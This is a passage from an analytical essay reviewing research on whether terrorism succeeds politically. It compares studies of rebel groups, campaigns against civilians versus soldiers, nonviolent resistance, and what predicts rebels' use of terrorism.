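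The objection is weaker for some attacks than for others. Few weak groups could have carried out the September 11 attacks, and a suicide bombing shows that some members will die for the cause. But a government deciding whether to concede has to consider a group's capacity to keep inflicting harm as well as its resolve.

### What each explanation predicts

The actor explanation depends on weak groups using terrorism more often than strong ones. The tactic explanation doesn't, since groups of any size might misjudge terrorism or use it for some other reason, such as comradeship. The two differ most clearly on groups of similar strength. If terrorism itself causes failure, groups that use it should do worse than equally strong groups that don't. Under the actor explanation, that gap should mostly disappear once researchers account for strength, goals and the opponent, though some of it might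 remain because researchers don't measure strength very well.

The useful comparison is between strong actors that use terrorism and strong actors that don't attack civilians. Finding that strong users of terrorism win more often than weak ones isn't enough to show that the tactic works, because strong groups should do better with almost any tactic.

| Question | Actor explanation | Tactic explanation | Terrorism as an effective signal |
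|---|---|---|---|
| Do weak groups use terrorism more? | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, because they can't win by force |
| Does the gap in outcomes survive controls for strength, goals and opponent? | No, or only a little of it | Yes | No, and it may reverse in favorable conditions |
| Do strong actors do better with the same tactic? | Yes, about as well as strong actors that avoid it | Perhaps better than weak ones, but worse than strong actors that avoid it | Yes, and sometimes better than strong actors that avoid it |

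## Rebel groups that use terrorism compared with those that do not

Civil wars let researchers compare rebel groups that use terrorism with those that don't. These groups want similar things from governments, such as independence or control of the state, but only some of them bomb markets and buses.

### Fortna's 104 rebel groups

In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), Fortna compared 104 rebel groups active in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She classified 24 of them as terrorist because they waged a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets to influence a wider audience. Her comparison covers only groups that fought a government on the scale of a civil war, so it excludes the tiny groups that make up most of the terrorist record.

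In her *Replication Data Notes*, Fortna says she identified the rebel groups that used terrorism from data the political scientist Jessica Stanton had collected on whether rebels used car bombs, suicide bombs and other small devices against places like restaurants, buses and markets. Shelling a town or bombing a military base or convoy didn't count. Her main measure also leaves out groups that bombed only infrastructure, such as power stations and pipelines, because those attacks rarely kill anyone.

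Seven groups therefore count as non-users although they did bomb civilian targets, and several of them did well, including the FMLN in El Salvador, the African National Congress, and the URNG, a Guatemalan guerrilla alliance that signed a peace accord in 1996. Excluding them from the terrorist category makes sense if terrorism hurts a group by making the public think the group wants to kill them, since a power cut doesn't give that impression. But Cronin described the African National Congress as succeeding despite killing civilians, so at least one of the seven is a borderline case. With only 24 groups on one side of the comparison, reclassifying three successes would make a noticeable difference.

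Fortna ranked outcomes from worst to best for the rebels as government victory, a war that fades out, a war that is still going on, a peace agreement and rebel victory. An agreement counts as a good outcome whatever its terms. She also took account of events after her period ended. The source data listed the Tamil Tigers' war as still going on, but she recorded a government victory because the Tigers were defeated in 2009. The Provisional IRA's war had faded out by the end of 1993, but she recorded an agreement because of the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. If the IRA is one of her 24 terrorist groups, as its record of bombing shops and pubs suggests, that decision made terrorism look more successful.

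Her data also cover factors that might affect both the choice of terrorism and the outcome. For the rebels, these include their strength relative to the government, whether they wanted independence, a transformed society or something more modest, and whether they differed from the government in religion. Country-level factors include democracy, income, population, mountainous terrain and location in Sub-Saharan Africa. The data also include whether other rebel groups were fighting the same government and how long the war had already lasted.

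None of the 24 terrorist groups won outright, but rebels seldom win outright with any tactic. Even if each group had had a 10 percent chance of victory, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that all 24 failed.

Two rebel groups that used terrorism have won wars since the period she studied. The Taliban, whose bombers killed about 100 people with an explosives-filled ambulance in Kabul in 2018, took over Afghanistan in 2021. In December 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian group that grew out of al-Qaida's local affiliate, led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Both groups held territory, had thousands of fighters and took the capital with an army. Their victories show that a strong group with a history of terrorism can win, but not that the terrorism helped.

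The results for agreements are stronger evidence. After controlling for the other factors, Fortna estimated that rebels who didn't use terrorism had a 6.6 percent chance of an agreement, compared with 1.0 percent for those who did. Her data split each war into one or more periods, each with its own start and end date, and the percentages are the chances for one period of an ongoing war, not for the war as a whole.

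As a rough calculation, suppose a war lasts for five stretches and only an agreement can end it. If the chance of an agreement in each stretch is 6.6 percent without terrorism and 1 percent with it, the chance of an agreement at some point in the war is $1 - 0.934^5$, or 29 percent, without terrorism and $1 - 0.99^5$, or 5 percent, with it.

Wars with terrorism also last longer. Fortna found that they ended at 0.41 times the rate of other wars. If that rate stays constant over time, the average war with terrorism lasts about 2.4 times as long. A longer war gives the two sides more chances to reach an agreement, so the five stretches in the example might become twelve, and the chance of an agreement would rise from 5 to 11 percent. That is still well below 29 percent, but the ratio is smaller than the 6.6 to 1 in the raw figures.

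A longer war can mean that the rebels are good at surviving or that neither side can end it. The Strauss Center's *Why Do Rebels Resort to Terrorism, and Does It Work?*, a summary of a talk by Fortna, reports her view that terrorism may help rebels survive in the short term by prolonging the conflict. She argues that it also undermines their political goals because it creates mistrust, reduces their popular support and spoils negotiations. A group that survives for twenty years without an agreement has met only its process goals.

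### How well the controls capture strength

The reliability of Fortna's comparison depends on how well she measures strength. She uses a five-point scale from much weaker than the government to much stronger, though no group in her data was much stronger. Most rebels are weaker than the government they fight, so groups with very different prospects can get the same rating. She took the scale from an existing dataset on rebel groups, and other researchers in the field use it too.

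More detailed measures seem to matter a good deal. In *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) collected yearly figures for 1975 to 2014 on how many fighters each side had and whether the rebels had a safe place to shelter them. Rebels with secure shelter inside the country were much less likely to be defeated or have to stop fighting. To win or get concessions, they needed both shelter and a large force. These results held when the researchers controlled for attacks on civilians by either side.

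De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca found that groups without territory also rely more on bombs, so shelter is a confounder. Fortna's control for mountains accounts for some of the difference in shelter, but presumably not much, so she could be overestimating how much terrorism hurts rebels' chances of success.

On the other hand, strength can explain her result only if weaker rebels use terrorism more. According to the Strauss Center summary, the relative strength of rebel groups seemed to have no effect on whether they used it, a question Fortna examined again in 2023. If that is right, correcting for strength should change the comparison very little. The finding may hold only within civil wars, though. A group has to be fairly strong to fight a civil war, so these data leave out the weakest groups, and including them might change the relationship.

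### What else could produce the gap

Fortna discusses how her sample could mislead, since it leaves out groups that never fought a civil war. The dataset she built on requires at least 25 battle deaths a year, which excludes groups like the Red Army Faction that used terrorism and little else. Nearly all such groups failed, so leaving them out probably makes terrorism look more effective than it would in a sample of all groups. But it doesn't bias the comparison among rebel armies, which is the useful one for judging what terrorism does to a capable group.

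Fortna's data also leave out the era of decolonization, because they begin in 1989. Terrorism's best-known successes came before then, including the campaigns of the Irgun in Palestine and the FLN in Algeria. Adding them would raise the success rate of groups that use terrorism. It would also raise the same problem as Crenshaw's cases, since both groups fought exhausted empires. Fortna's results therefore apply to rebels fighting mostly their own governments, which usually have nowhere to withdraw to.

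Few groups in her data changed tactics, so the most useful comparison, between the same group with and without terrorism, isn't possible. Groups that bomb civilians throughout a war also differ from groups that never do in their leaders, supporters and enemies, and any of these differences could affect the outcome.

Fortna also acknowledges that a trait she didn't measure could produce the gap, and discipline is a good candidate. A group whose commanders can't control their fighters is more likely to kill civilians, and it is less likely to get an agreement because it can't credibly promise peace. Terrorism would then be a result of poor discipline and not a cause of the failure.

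An invented example shows how strong such a trait would have to be. Suppose disciplined groups reach an agreement in 8 percent of observations, undisciplined groups never do, and terrorism has no effect. To produce Fortna's numbers exactly, disciplined groups would have to account for 82.5 percent of the observations of non-users and only 12.5 percent of the observations of users:

$$0.825 \times 8\% = 6.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.125 \times 8\% = 1.0\%$$

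Discipline could explain the whole gap only if it separated the two sets of groups almost completely and undisciplined groups never reached agreements. That seems unlikely, but discipline could easily explain part of the gap. If half of the users' observations came from disciplined groups, users would reach agreements 4 percent of the time even if terrorism had no effect, and terrorism would account only for the drop from 4 to 1 percent. Fortna's estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 24 groups, so I trust its direction more than its size.

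### Campaigns against civilians and campaigns against soldiers

Abrahms (2012) found the same pattern outside civil wars. *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* compared 125 violent campaigns, and those that mainly attacked civilians won concessions significantly less often than those that mainly attacked the military. His 2006 study had not adjusted statistically for the strength of the groups. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, the 2012 study controlled for the fighting capacity of both sides and the scale of the group's aims, and the difference remained.

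The larger number of campaigns adds less evidence than it seems to, because many of the 125 must share a group with others. Abrahms again drew on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations, which had only a few dozen names. If Hezbollah fights three campaigns, its discipline, money and Iranian support affect all three. The list also omits the groups described above, such as those that won and then stopped fighting.

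Abrahms and Fortna also classify groups differently. Abrahms goes by a group's main target, so a rebel army that mostly attacks soldiers but occasionally blows up a train counts as a guerrilla group. Fortna goes by whether the group used terrorism systematically at all. Abrahms's 2006 study therefore treats the Tamil Tigers as a guerrilla group and counts them as one of its three successes, while in Fortna's data they are almost certainly a terrorist group that lost. Both studies associate terrorism with failure, but they don't always classify the same groups as terrorist.

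Studies of African civil wars give good reason to doubt Abrahms's view that the question is nearly settled. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), he wrote that researchers with different samples had confirmed his finding, and that the few groups that got their way by attacking civilians were exceptions. In an exchange with Krause published by H-Diplo/ISSF, he called the empirical literature "rather united" on the view that terrorism lowers the odds of success in bargaining.

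### African wars in which attacks seemed to pay

Jakana Thomas thought that earlier studies had looked too late in the process. Governments usually refuse to talk to rebels, and a group that gets to negotiate has already gained recognition and a hearing for its demands. For *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), she studied fighting between African governments and 106 rebel groups from 1989 to 2010. For each month of fighting, she recorded whether the two sides held formal talks and how many concessions the government offered in response to the rebels' demands. She identified 45 of the groups as having used terrorism.

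Her argument is about the power to hurt, meaning the ability to impose costs that the other side can't return. It runs as follows:

1. Rebels attack local politicians, officials and civilians who support the government.
2. The government fails to protect them, or it strikes back at whole communities because it can't find the attackers.
3. Civilians conclude that siding with the government is dangerous and turn to the rebels for protection.
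4. The rebels gain control of people and territory, and the government loses it.
5. The government's prospects in the war get worse, so it offers talks and concessions.

Thomas found that each additional attack in one month multiplied the odds of formal talks in the next by about 1.16. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) With her other variables at their averages, she estimated the chance of talks in the next month at about 30 percent for a group that carried out no attacks and 88 percent for one that carried out 20. The 30 percent looks too high, since she recorded only 403 months with talks, at most 18 percent of the 2,220 months she analyzed. The 1.16 figure is probably more reliable than the percentages.

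After a month with five attacks, rebel groups also received about 1.4 times as many substantial concessions in the next month as they did after a month with none. After a month with ten attacks, they received 1.9 times as many. To test the objection that terrorism wins only process goals, Thomas reran the analysis without concessions on security, food, medicine and supplies. Attacks were still associated with more political concessions, although the effect was about a third smaller.

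In her results, a group's strength mattered more than its tactics. Moving up one step on her scale of rebel strength, which comes from the same dataset as Fortna's, nearly tripled the expected number of substantial concessions. A group would need about 17 more attacks a month to get the same increase, and the average in her data was 0.36 a month.

Thomas's result may not show cause and effect. She counted only successful attacks, meaning ones that caused damage, so a high count is partly a sign of a competent group. Her measure of strength has only four levels, so it may miss that a rebel army is winning, which could lead it both to bomb more and to get more offers. Her controls for battle deaths and for whether the group was the government's main opponent reduce this problem. Rebels may also step up attacks to improve their position when they know talks are coming. Thomas measured attacks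 one month before talks and checked lags of two and three months, but plans for negotiations are often known earlier.

Offers are also easier to get than settlements. A government can offer a ceasefire or a new venue and be at war again two months later, and monthly data will still show progress. Fortna measures whether the war ended in an agreement. Terrorism may make governments negotiate more often and also make the talks more likely to collapse, which would fit her finding that wars in which rebels use terrorism last longer.

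In *Too Much of a Bad Thing* (2013), Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman studied more than a hundred African insurgencies since the Cold War. They found that a negotiated settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to about 400 a month, and less likely beyond that. They summarized the study in *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*, published by Good Authority.

They explain the rising part of the curve by arguing that a massacre hurts the government even when the rebels commit it, because a government has to keep order to win, whereas rebels benefit from disorder. A massacre also shows that the rebels are prepared for a long and brutal war. They think the curve then falls because rebels who expect to win start to refuse the government's offers. They report preliminary evidence that the odds of a rebel victory rise as the odds of a settlement fall.

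The turning point, beyond which more killing stops helping, is uncertain. Wood's *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, an earlier summary of the same research, put it at a rate approaching thousands of civilians a month. Even the lower figure of 400 deaths a month is 4,800 a year, more than one and a half times the toll of September 11 every year, and far beyond what most terrorist groups could manage. If the curve applied to ordinary terrorist groups, more killing would help nearly all of them, yet they almost never get a settlement. The curve more likely describes armies that control people and territory and can kill on that scale because they are strong.

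A settlement is also an imperfect measure of rebel success. Wood and Kathman reason that rebels are usually the weaker side, so a settlement probably gives them something they couldn't have won by fighting. Many do, but others mainly give a losing army an amnesty.

### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

The four comparisons differ in almost everything except their subject.

| Study | Groups compared | What counts as terrorism | What counts as success | Result for users |
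|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | 104 rebel groups worldwide | Systematic, deadly bombing of public civilian targets | An agreement or a rebel victory | Worse |
| Abrahms (2012) | 125 campaigns by groups on the US list | Attacking mainly civilians, not the military | Concessions on main political goals | Worse |
| Thomas | 106 African rebel groups | Number of successful domestic attacks on nonmilitary targets | Formal talks and concessions in the next month | Better |
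| Wood and Kathman | More than 100 African insurgencies | Number of civilians killed on purpose | A negotiated settlement | Better up to about 400 deaths a month |

Different measures of terrorism give conflicting results, most clearly in Africa. Thomas counts 42 percent of African rebel groups as users of terrorism, while Fortna finds no group in Sub-Saharan Africa that used it. Thomas's figure includes North Africa, but the main reason for the difference is that she used the Global Terrorism Database, which covers assassinations, armed assaults and kidnappings as well as bombings. Fortna used Stanton's measure, which is based on bombings, but rebels in Sub-Saharan Africa mostly killed civilians with guns and machetes in the countryside.

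Fortna's comparison group therefore contains some of the most brutal rebels of the period. RENAMO massacred villagers in Mozambique and got a peace agreement in 1992. The Revolutionary United Front, which cut off civilians' hands in Sierra Leone, got government posts in an agreement in 1999. Fortna counts both as successes for groups that did not use terrorism. A control for Sub-Saharan Africa reduces the influence of these cases by giving the region its own baseline, so that the estimate depends mainly on groups elsewhere. Even so, her result shows only that rebels who bomb civilians in public places do worse than rebels who don't. Because some of the latter kill civilians in other ways, it doesn't show that rebels who spare civilians do better than rebels who don't.

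Thomas's theory supports a similar conclusion because it is about selective violence, in which rebels choose victims for helping the government and everyone else can see how to stay safe. She notes that indiscriminate attacks can be counterproductive, citing research by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. If terrorism is defined as indiscriminate violence, much of what she describes is not terrorism. Bus passengers can't avoid the next bomb by changing sides, so bombing a bus can't work by the mechanism she proposes, except by provoking the government into overreacting.

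The two studies also differ in whom the violence is meant to influence. Thomas left out attacks across borders, and the civilians in her study live in the territory the rebels are fighting for. They may decide the war by choosing which side to feed and which to inform on. Abrahms's sample includes groups that attack foreigners, who can't join the rebels and can only press their own government to give in or retaliate. Thomas suggests that this difference, along with Abrahms's exclusion of groups in long civil wars of attrition, may help explain their opposite results.

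The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rebels who coerce a local population they partly control seem to make some gains in bargaining, at least in weak states. Bombing the public to make a government give in is associated with fewer agreements. The African studies don't test such bombing separately, so they are weak evidence against Fortna, though better evidence against the broader claim that governments never reward attacks on civilians.

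### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

All of these groups were violent, so the comparisons can't show how they would have done without fighting. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which they expanded into a book in 2011. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

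Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan explain the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mainly by participation. Many more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, because protesting is less dangerous, takes less training and raises fewer moral doubts. In their data, the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for the average violent one. Large crowds are harder to ignore, and soldiers are more likely to refuse to shoot at people who resemble their own families.

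Critics doubt that the violent and nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data are comparable. Violent campaigns mostly entered the data by causing 1,000 battle deaths, and nonviolent ones by attracting 1,000 participants. A protest movement that the police broke up in its first week may have left no record, and missing failures like this would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan knew about this problem and asked experts to help find campaigns they had missed, but nobody can be sure how many are still missing.

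People may also turn to violence where peaceful protest has no chance, in which case violent campaigns face harsher opponents on average. To address this, Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for regime type and repression, and nonviolent campaigns still did better. They also compared violent and nonviolent movements within the same countries, such as Iran and the Philippines. These comparisons hold the regime roughly constant, though the movements still differ in their aims and following.

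Researchers also dispute which campaigns count as nonviolent. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that many campaigns classified as nonviolent had involved rioting and street fighting, that the data left out a number of nonviolent failures, and that the advantage of nonviolence weakens once researchers correct for both. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots and other unarmed violence in authoritarian states were associated with political liberalization. Even if these critics are right, their findings blur the line between peaceful and violent protest without showing that terrorism works any better, since throwing stones at the police is very different from bombing a market.

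Chenoweth and Stephan's violent category includes guerrilla wars of every kind, even those that mostly spared civilians, so their result concerns armed struggle in general, not terrorism specifically. It also depends heavily on the campaign's goal. Four of the 41 violent campaigns for secession succeeded, while all four nonviolent ones failed, which gives separatists little guidance on which method works better. Thomas mentions a study of self-determination movements by Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, who found that violence made concessions more likely only in the year a civil war began.

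Both success rates have fallen since. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. The gap is still wide, but it may be due as much to the causes as to the methods. A cause that can bring 200,000 people into the street starts with an advantage that a few dozen militants don't have. The Red Army Faction, for example, would have been too small to count as a nonviolent campaign even if it had given up violence.

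## Whether weaker groups are more likely to use terrorism

The simplest actor explanation depends on weak groups choosing terrorism more often than strong ones. Crenshaw gave a plausible reason why they would, and most writers on terrorism have assumed that they do. Few have checked this assumption against data on groups that could have chosen another tactic.

### Fortna's test

In *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, Fortna (2023) tested whether weaker rebel organizations were more likely to use terrorism in civil conflicts between 1970 and 2013. In 2015, she had studied how rebels who used terrorism fared.

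As before, she counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians. She left out violence meant to make local people cooperate or stop them from informing, because almost all rebels (and almost all governments fighting them) use it. She also left out assassinations of prominent civilians, because they are hard to distinguish from killings of ordinary people accused of helping the enemy. This narrow definition should favor the conventional view, because leaving a bomb in a crowd is easier than killing a particular official or attacking a base, so weak groups should rely on it the most.

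People mean different things by a weak group, so Fortna used many measures of weakness. She also tried several ways of attributing attacks to groups, and counted both attacks and deaths. Her summary, *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, gives the results for each kind of weakness.

| What "weak" might mean | Link with terrorism |
|---|---|
| Less fighting capacity than the government | None, except that the very few groups as strong as the government or stronger seem to use it less |
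| Facing a capable state | None |
| Little popular support | None for using terrorism or for the number of attacks, but in ethnic conflicts less popular groups kill more people |
| Holding no territory | None |
| Being at an early or late stage of the conflict | None |
| Lacking mountains or forests to hide in | Possibly less terrorism |
| Being close to defeat | Possibly less terrorism |

The last two rows are the opposite of what the conventional view predicts. The first row is an exception, but al-Shabaab in Somalia and the Pakistani Taliban, among others, don't follow its pattern. The Tamil Tigers, the only rebels of recent decades with both a navy and an air force, were notorious for terrorism. A Hamas official once defended his group's methods by saying that it had no Apache helicopters, but Fortna points out that hardly any rebels have them and most rebels don't use terrorism.

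Random errors in a rating tend to hide a real relationship, so bad measurement can produce a null result. I doubt this explains everything, because so many different measures failed to show the expected pattern, but a modest effect could have gone undetected by all of them.

Two features of the test make it easier to reconcile with the theories of weak groups. First, Bueno de Mesquita's model predicts that weak rebels will use irregular tactics, which include ambushing soldiers as well as bombing markets, so weakness could push rebels out of conventional war without pushing them toward attacks on civilians. Second, Fortna's count doesn't measure how much a group relies on terrorism. If a group with 200 fighters and one with 20,000 each bomb ten markets in a year, their counts are equal, but the bombings may be nearly all that the first group does and a small part of what the second does.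 De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca's result on territory was about the share of attacks that were bombings, so both findings could easily be right.

### The missing weak end

The strongest reply to Fortna is that the threshold of 25 battle deaths a year keeps very weak groups out of civil war data. Excluding one end of a scale can hide a relationship that is obvious across the full range. Here is an invented example with 520 armed groups.

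| Strength | Groups | Use terrorism | In civil war data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few dozen members | 300 | 240 (80%) | No |
| A few hundred | 100 | 50 (50%) | No |
| Small rebel force | 60 | 18 (30%) | Yes |
| Medium rebel force | 40 | 11 (28%) | Yes |
| Large rebel army | 20 | 5 (25%) | Yes |

Across all five rows, the share of groups using terrorism drops from 80 to 25 percent as strength rises. A researcher who saw only the last three rows would find a drop from 30 to 25 percent. With 60 groups at one end and 20 at the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time, so the researcher would report no significant relationship.

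More seriously, the threshold of 25 battle deaths may make weak groups look less likely to use terrorism than they are, because whether a weak group reaches it depends partly on its tactics. Suppose that of 100 equally weak groups, 60 bomb civilians and 40 ambush soldiers. Ambushes lead to battles and bombings mostly don't, so perhaps 30 of the groups that ambush soldiers but only 10 of the groups that bomb civilians cause 25 battle deaths. The civil war data would then contain 40 of these groups, and only a quarter of them would use terrorism, although the true share is 60 percent.

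Fortna's finding that very weak rebels were no more likely to use terrorism than weak ones is evidence against this reply. If terrorism became steadily more common as groups got weaker, we might expect some sign of it among the weakest groups in her data. But even those groups could fight an army, so this is only weak evidence about a group of 30 people.

Adding the small groups from terrorism databases would predetermine the answer, because nearly every small group in the resulting list would be there for having used terrorism. *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, a 2013 conference paper by Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer, describes a dataset of 580 organizations active between 1998 and 2007. It includes groups that had carried out at least one attack in the Global Terrorism Database or had fought in a conflict that met the 25-death threshold. Of the 580, 538 had a recorded terrorist attack, and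 the other 42 qualified only by fighting.

The answer depends on which groups one considers. Terrorism must be very rare among small political organizations as a whole. It is probably common among those that have already decided on violence, since they can't do much else. Nobody has a good list of either population, so I'd treat the second claim as likely but not established.

### Small groups that never kill

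The small groups in terrorism databases are also less violent than the label "terrorist" suggests. *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) found that only 39 percent of the 395 terrorist organizations that operated between 1998 and 2005 had killed anyone.

Some of these groups presumably tried to kill and failed, and others never meant to. Larger groups and groups with more allies were more likely to have killed someone, which fits the idea that killing takes some capacity. Leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were much less likely to kill than religious ones, which looks more like a choice than a lack of capacity. Asal and Rethemeyer also blame "dilettantism," meaning that some groups weren't serious enough about terrorism to become lethal.

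This complicates the reply to Fortna. A group that burns an empty office at night appears in the databases, but it isn't attacking civilians in the sense used here, and it wouldn't count as a user of terrorism under Fortna's definition either. If many of the smallest groups are like that, terrorism may be less common among the very weakest groups than a count of listed groups implies. It might even be most common among groups of middling strength.

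It also means that the record of failure includes many groups that hardly tried the tactic, and these groups provide little support for either explanation. An anarchist cell that damages a few bank branches doesn't test whether killing civilians wins concessions, and its failure to change government policy needs no special explanation.

Among groups that use terrorism, the stronger ones kill more people. In *The Nature of the Beast*, a companion article on how many people each organization killed, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) found that size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups predicted lethality. Age, state sponsorship and the characteristics of the home country did not. In the later conference paper, alliances were associated with more killing, and so were rivalries, perhaps even more strongly. Allies can share weapons, bomb-making skills and information about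 the police, while rivals may be trying to outdo each other.

A group of 5,000 will usually kill more people than a group of 50 by any method, so a higher civilian death toll doesn't mean that strong groups depend on terrorism more. If the larger group kills 100 civilians a year and the smaller one kills five, the larger group's total is 20 times as high, but it kills only a fifth as many per member.

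Size is also partly a product of earlier attacks. In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) studied terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups tend to attack more often as they grow and gain experience. They explain this as a feedback loop in which attacks bring growth and growth brings more attacks. A group that a database lists as large may therefore have been tiny when it took up terrorism, which would hide some of the relationship between weakness and the choice to use terrorism. This is a reason to measure strength at the start of a campaign, although records are poorest then.

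The loop also works only for groups that survive long enough to attack repeatedly, and most small groups don't. Asal and colleagues cite research finding that terrorist groups are less likely to survive in more capable states, so efficient policing probably keeps more weak groups off the lists.

### Two kinds of state strength

A rebel group is weak or strong only in relation to a government, and governments can be strong in different ways. In a working paper with Cullen Hendrix, Joseph Young separated a state's military capacity from its administrative capacity, meaning how well its bureaucracy works. Young, in *Weapon of the Weak?*, explains why the two might have opposite effects:

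1. A strong army makes open rebellion hopeless, so opponents who still want to use violence turn to terrorism.
2. A competent bureaucracy knows its population well and can find violent groups early.
3. The same bureaucracy gives people a way to pursue complaints without violence, so fewer of them want to fight.

Their data fit this pattern. States with strong armies suffered many more attacks on average, and at any level of military strength, states with better administration suffered fewer. States with weak armies and good bureaucracies suffered the fewest, averaging 2.1 attacks a year. The United States, Britain and France, which are strong in both respects, suffered more than that but far fewer than Russia, Colombia or Burma.

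If Hendrix and Young are right, a single measure of state strength could easily show no effect on terrorism. Militarily strong states also tend to have better bureaucracies. Military strength is associated with more attacks and a good bureaucracy prevents them, so the two effects would partly cancel out. That might explain why Fortna found no link between state capacity and terrorism. The weapon-of-the-weak view would then hold in a narrower form, in which rebels turn to terrorism because the army is too strong to fight.

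The evidence for cause and effect is thin, though. A reader of Young's summary objected that the conditions that shape how much states spend on soldiers and civil servants could also affect terrorism. Governments may also build up their armies because they are under attack. A country's total number of attacks can rise because more groups form or because existing groups attack more, so a rise is weak evidence of how a given group picks its tactics.

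### What does predict terrorism

If military weakness predicts so little among rebels, other traits must explain why some use terrorism and others don't. Polo and González report in *The Power to Resist* that almost half of the rebel groups active between 1970 and 2011 never used it. They argue that rebels use terrorism to win supporters, and that this works only under certain conditions.

Most rebels need local people for recruits, money and shelter, and killing civilians can drive those people away. Polo and González think the risk is worth taking when the government has a history of indiscriminate repression, which makes provocation more likely to work, or when the rebels have exclusive ties to one ethnic or religious group. Such rebels can bomb members of other groups without hitting their own supporters, and retaliation against their community makes the community depend more on the rebels.

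In Syria's civil war, ISIS drew its support from Sunni Muslims and attacked Shiites, Kurds and Christians. The Free Syrian Army wanted supporters from every community, so it had no obvious out-group to attack, and it generally avoided terrorism.

Rebels could also win people over by providing services such as schools and courts, but that takes money and staff. Polo and González therefore expect terrorism to follow heavy battlefield losses, when rebels most need support and are least able to provide services. They tested this with monthly data on rebel groups in Africa, Asia and the Middle East from 1989 to 2009. Of 159 groups that had suffered losses, 55 percent used terrorism if the government had a record of indiscriminate repression, compared with 31 percent if it didn't. Among the same groups, 55 percent of those with exclusive ethnic or religious ties used terrorism, compared with 32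 percent of those without them.

Their statistical model shows how losses can push rebels either way. Let $R$ be the government's past repression on a scale from 1 to 5, and let $L$ be the share of its troops that a group lost in the previous month. In their estimates, losses change the logarithm of the odds of terrorism by

$$(-10.8 + 3.28\,R)\,L$$

The bracket is negative when $R$ is below about 3.3 and positive when it is above. If a group loses a tenth of its troops, its odds of using terrorism in the next month fall by about a third when the government's score is 2 and rise by about three-quarters when the score is 5. After the same loss, the odds rise by about a third for groups with exclusive ties and fall by about a fifth for groups without them.

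An average across all rebels would mix these opposite responses, so it could be close to zero even though losses strongly affect some groups. That may partly explain Fortna's null results on groups close to defeat. I put more weight on the finding about ethnic and religious ties than on the one about repression, because repression's effect on whether a group used terrorism is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

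A group's source of income also matters, according to Page Fortna, Nicholas Lotito and Michael Rubin, who argued in 2018 that rebels who live off local civilians have to avoid disgusting them, while rebels with other income don't. The three found more terrorism among groups that funded their wars with natural resources, such as drugs or gems. Polo and González provide some independent support, since they found that rebels with foreign backing had nearly twice the odds of attacking private citizens in a given month. But their own explanation seems to conflict with this one, because they argue that rebels use terrorism precisely when they need civilian support. Both explanations could hold if the choice depends on whose support the rebels need, since a group that relies on the goodwill of the whole population has to be careful, but one that needs only its own sect can kill outside it.

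In an earlier comparison of rebel groups, Fortna also linked terrorism to democracy and to religious difference between the rebels and the government. Polo and González likewise found more terrorism against democracies. Rebels may expect elected governments to give in to a frightened public, or they may find open societies easier to attack. Some of this difference may not be real, because the databases rely on news reports and newspapers in democracies are freer to report attacks.

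In the same models, rebels who faced more competing groups used terrorism less, which is hard to reconcile with the outbidding argument and with the earlier finding that rivalries are associated with more killing. Rebels with a strong central leadership also used it less than factionalized ones. Their odds of using it in a given month were about 37 percent lower in one of the two main models and 28 percent lower in the other, though the second difference could be due to chance. For attacks on private citizens alone, the estimate was smaller and never statistically significant.

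### Which actor explanations survive

The actor explanation does worst when applied to rebel armies. If weak rebels are no more likely than strong ones to bomb civilians, weakness can't explain why those that do get fewer peace agreements. The measures of strength could be too crude to detect a relationship, but it would have to be a strong one to account for much of the gap in peace agreements.

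Weakness can still explain most of the long record of failure, even if weak groups don't prefer terrorism. Suppose that nine in ten armed groups are small and have almost no chance of winning, and that small and large groups are equally likely to use terrorism. Nine in ten terrorist groups will then be small, and nearly all of those will fail. This could produce the success rates of 4 to 10 percent that Jones and Libicki report, even if Fortna's null result held for groups of every size. The rates would be low because few groups of any kind can force a government to change course.

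Some factor other than weakness could also lead groups both to use terrorism and to fail. Exclusive ties to one sect make it easier to kill outsiders, and presumably also make it harder to build a coalition or reach a settlement that the rest of the country accepts. Rebels with foreign money can keep fighting after their own people would have preferred a deal. Factionalized groups can't promise peace convincingly, and modest evidence suggests that they use more terrorism. Fortna's 2015 comparison controlled for religious difference and democracy, so those two are unlikely to explain much of the gap she found. Foreign funding and factional leadership are more plausible explanations.

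A group may also turn to terrorism because it has just lost a large part of its army, in which case it was already heading for defeat. Polo and González's evidence suggests this happens mainly to groups with exclusive ties or repressive opponents. A strength rating that stays the same for years would not reflect such a loss. Comparing outcomes for groups that had similar recent losses but differed in whether they turned to terrorism would be a better test than comparing weak groups with strong ones.

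## Experiments and natural experiments on public reactions

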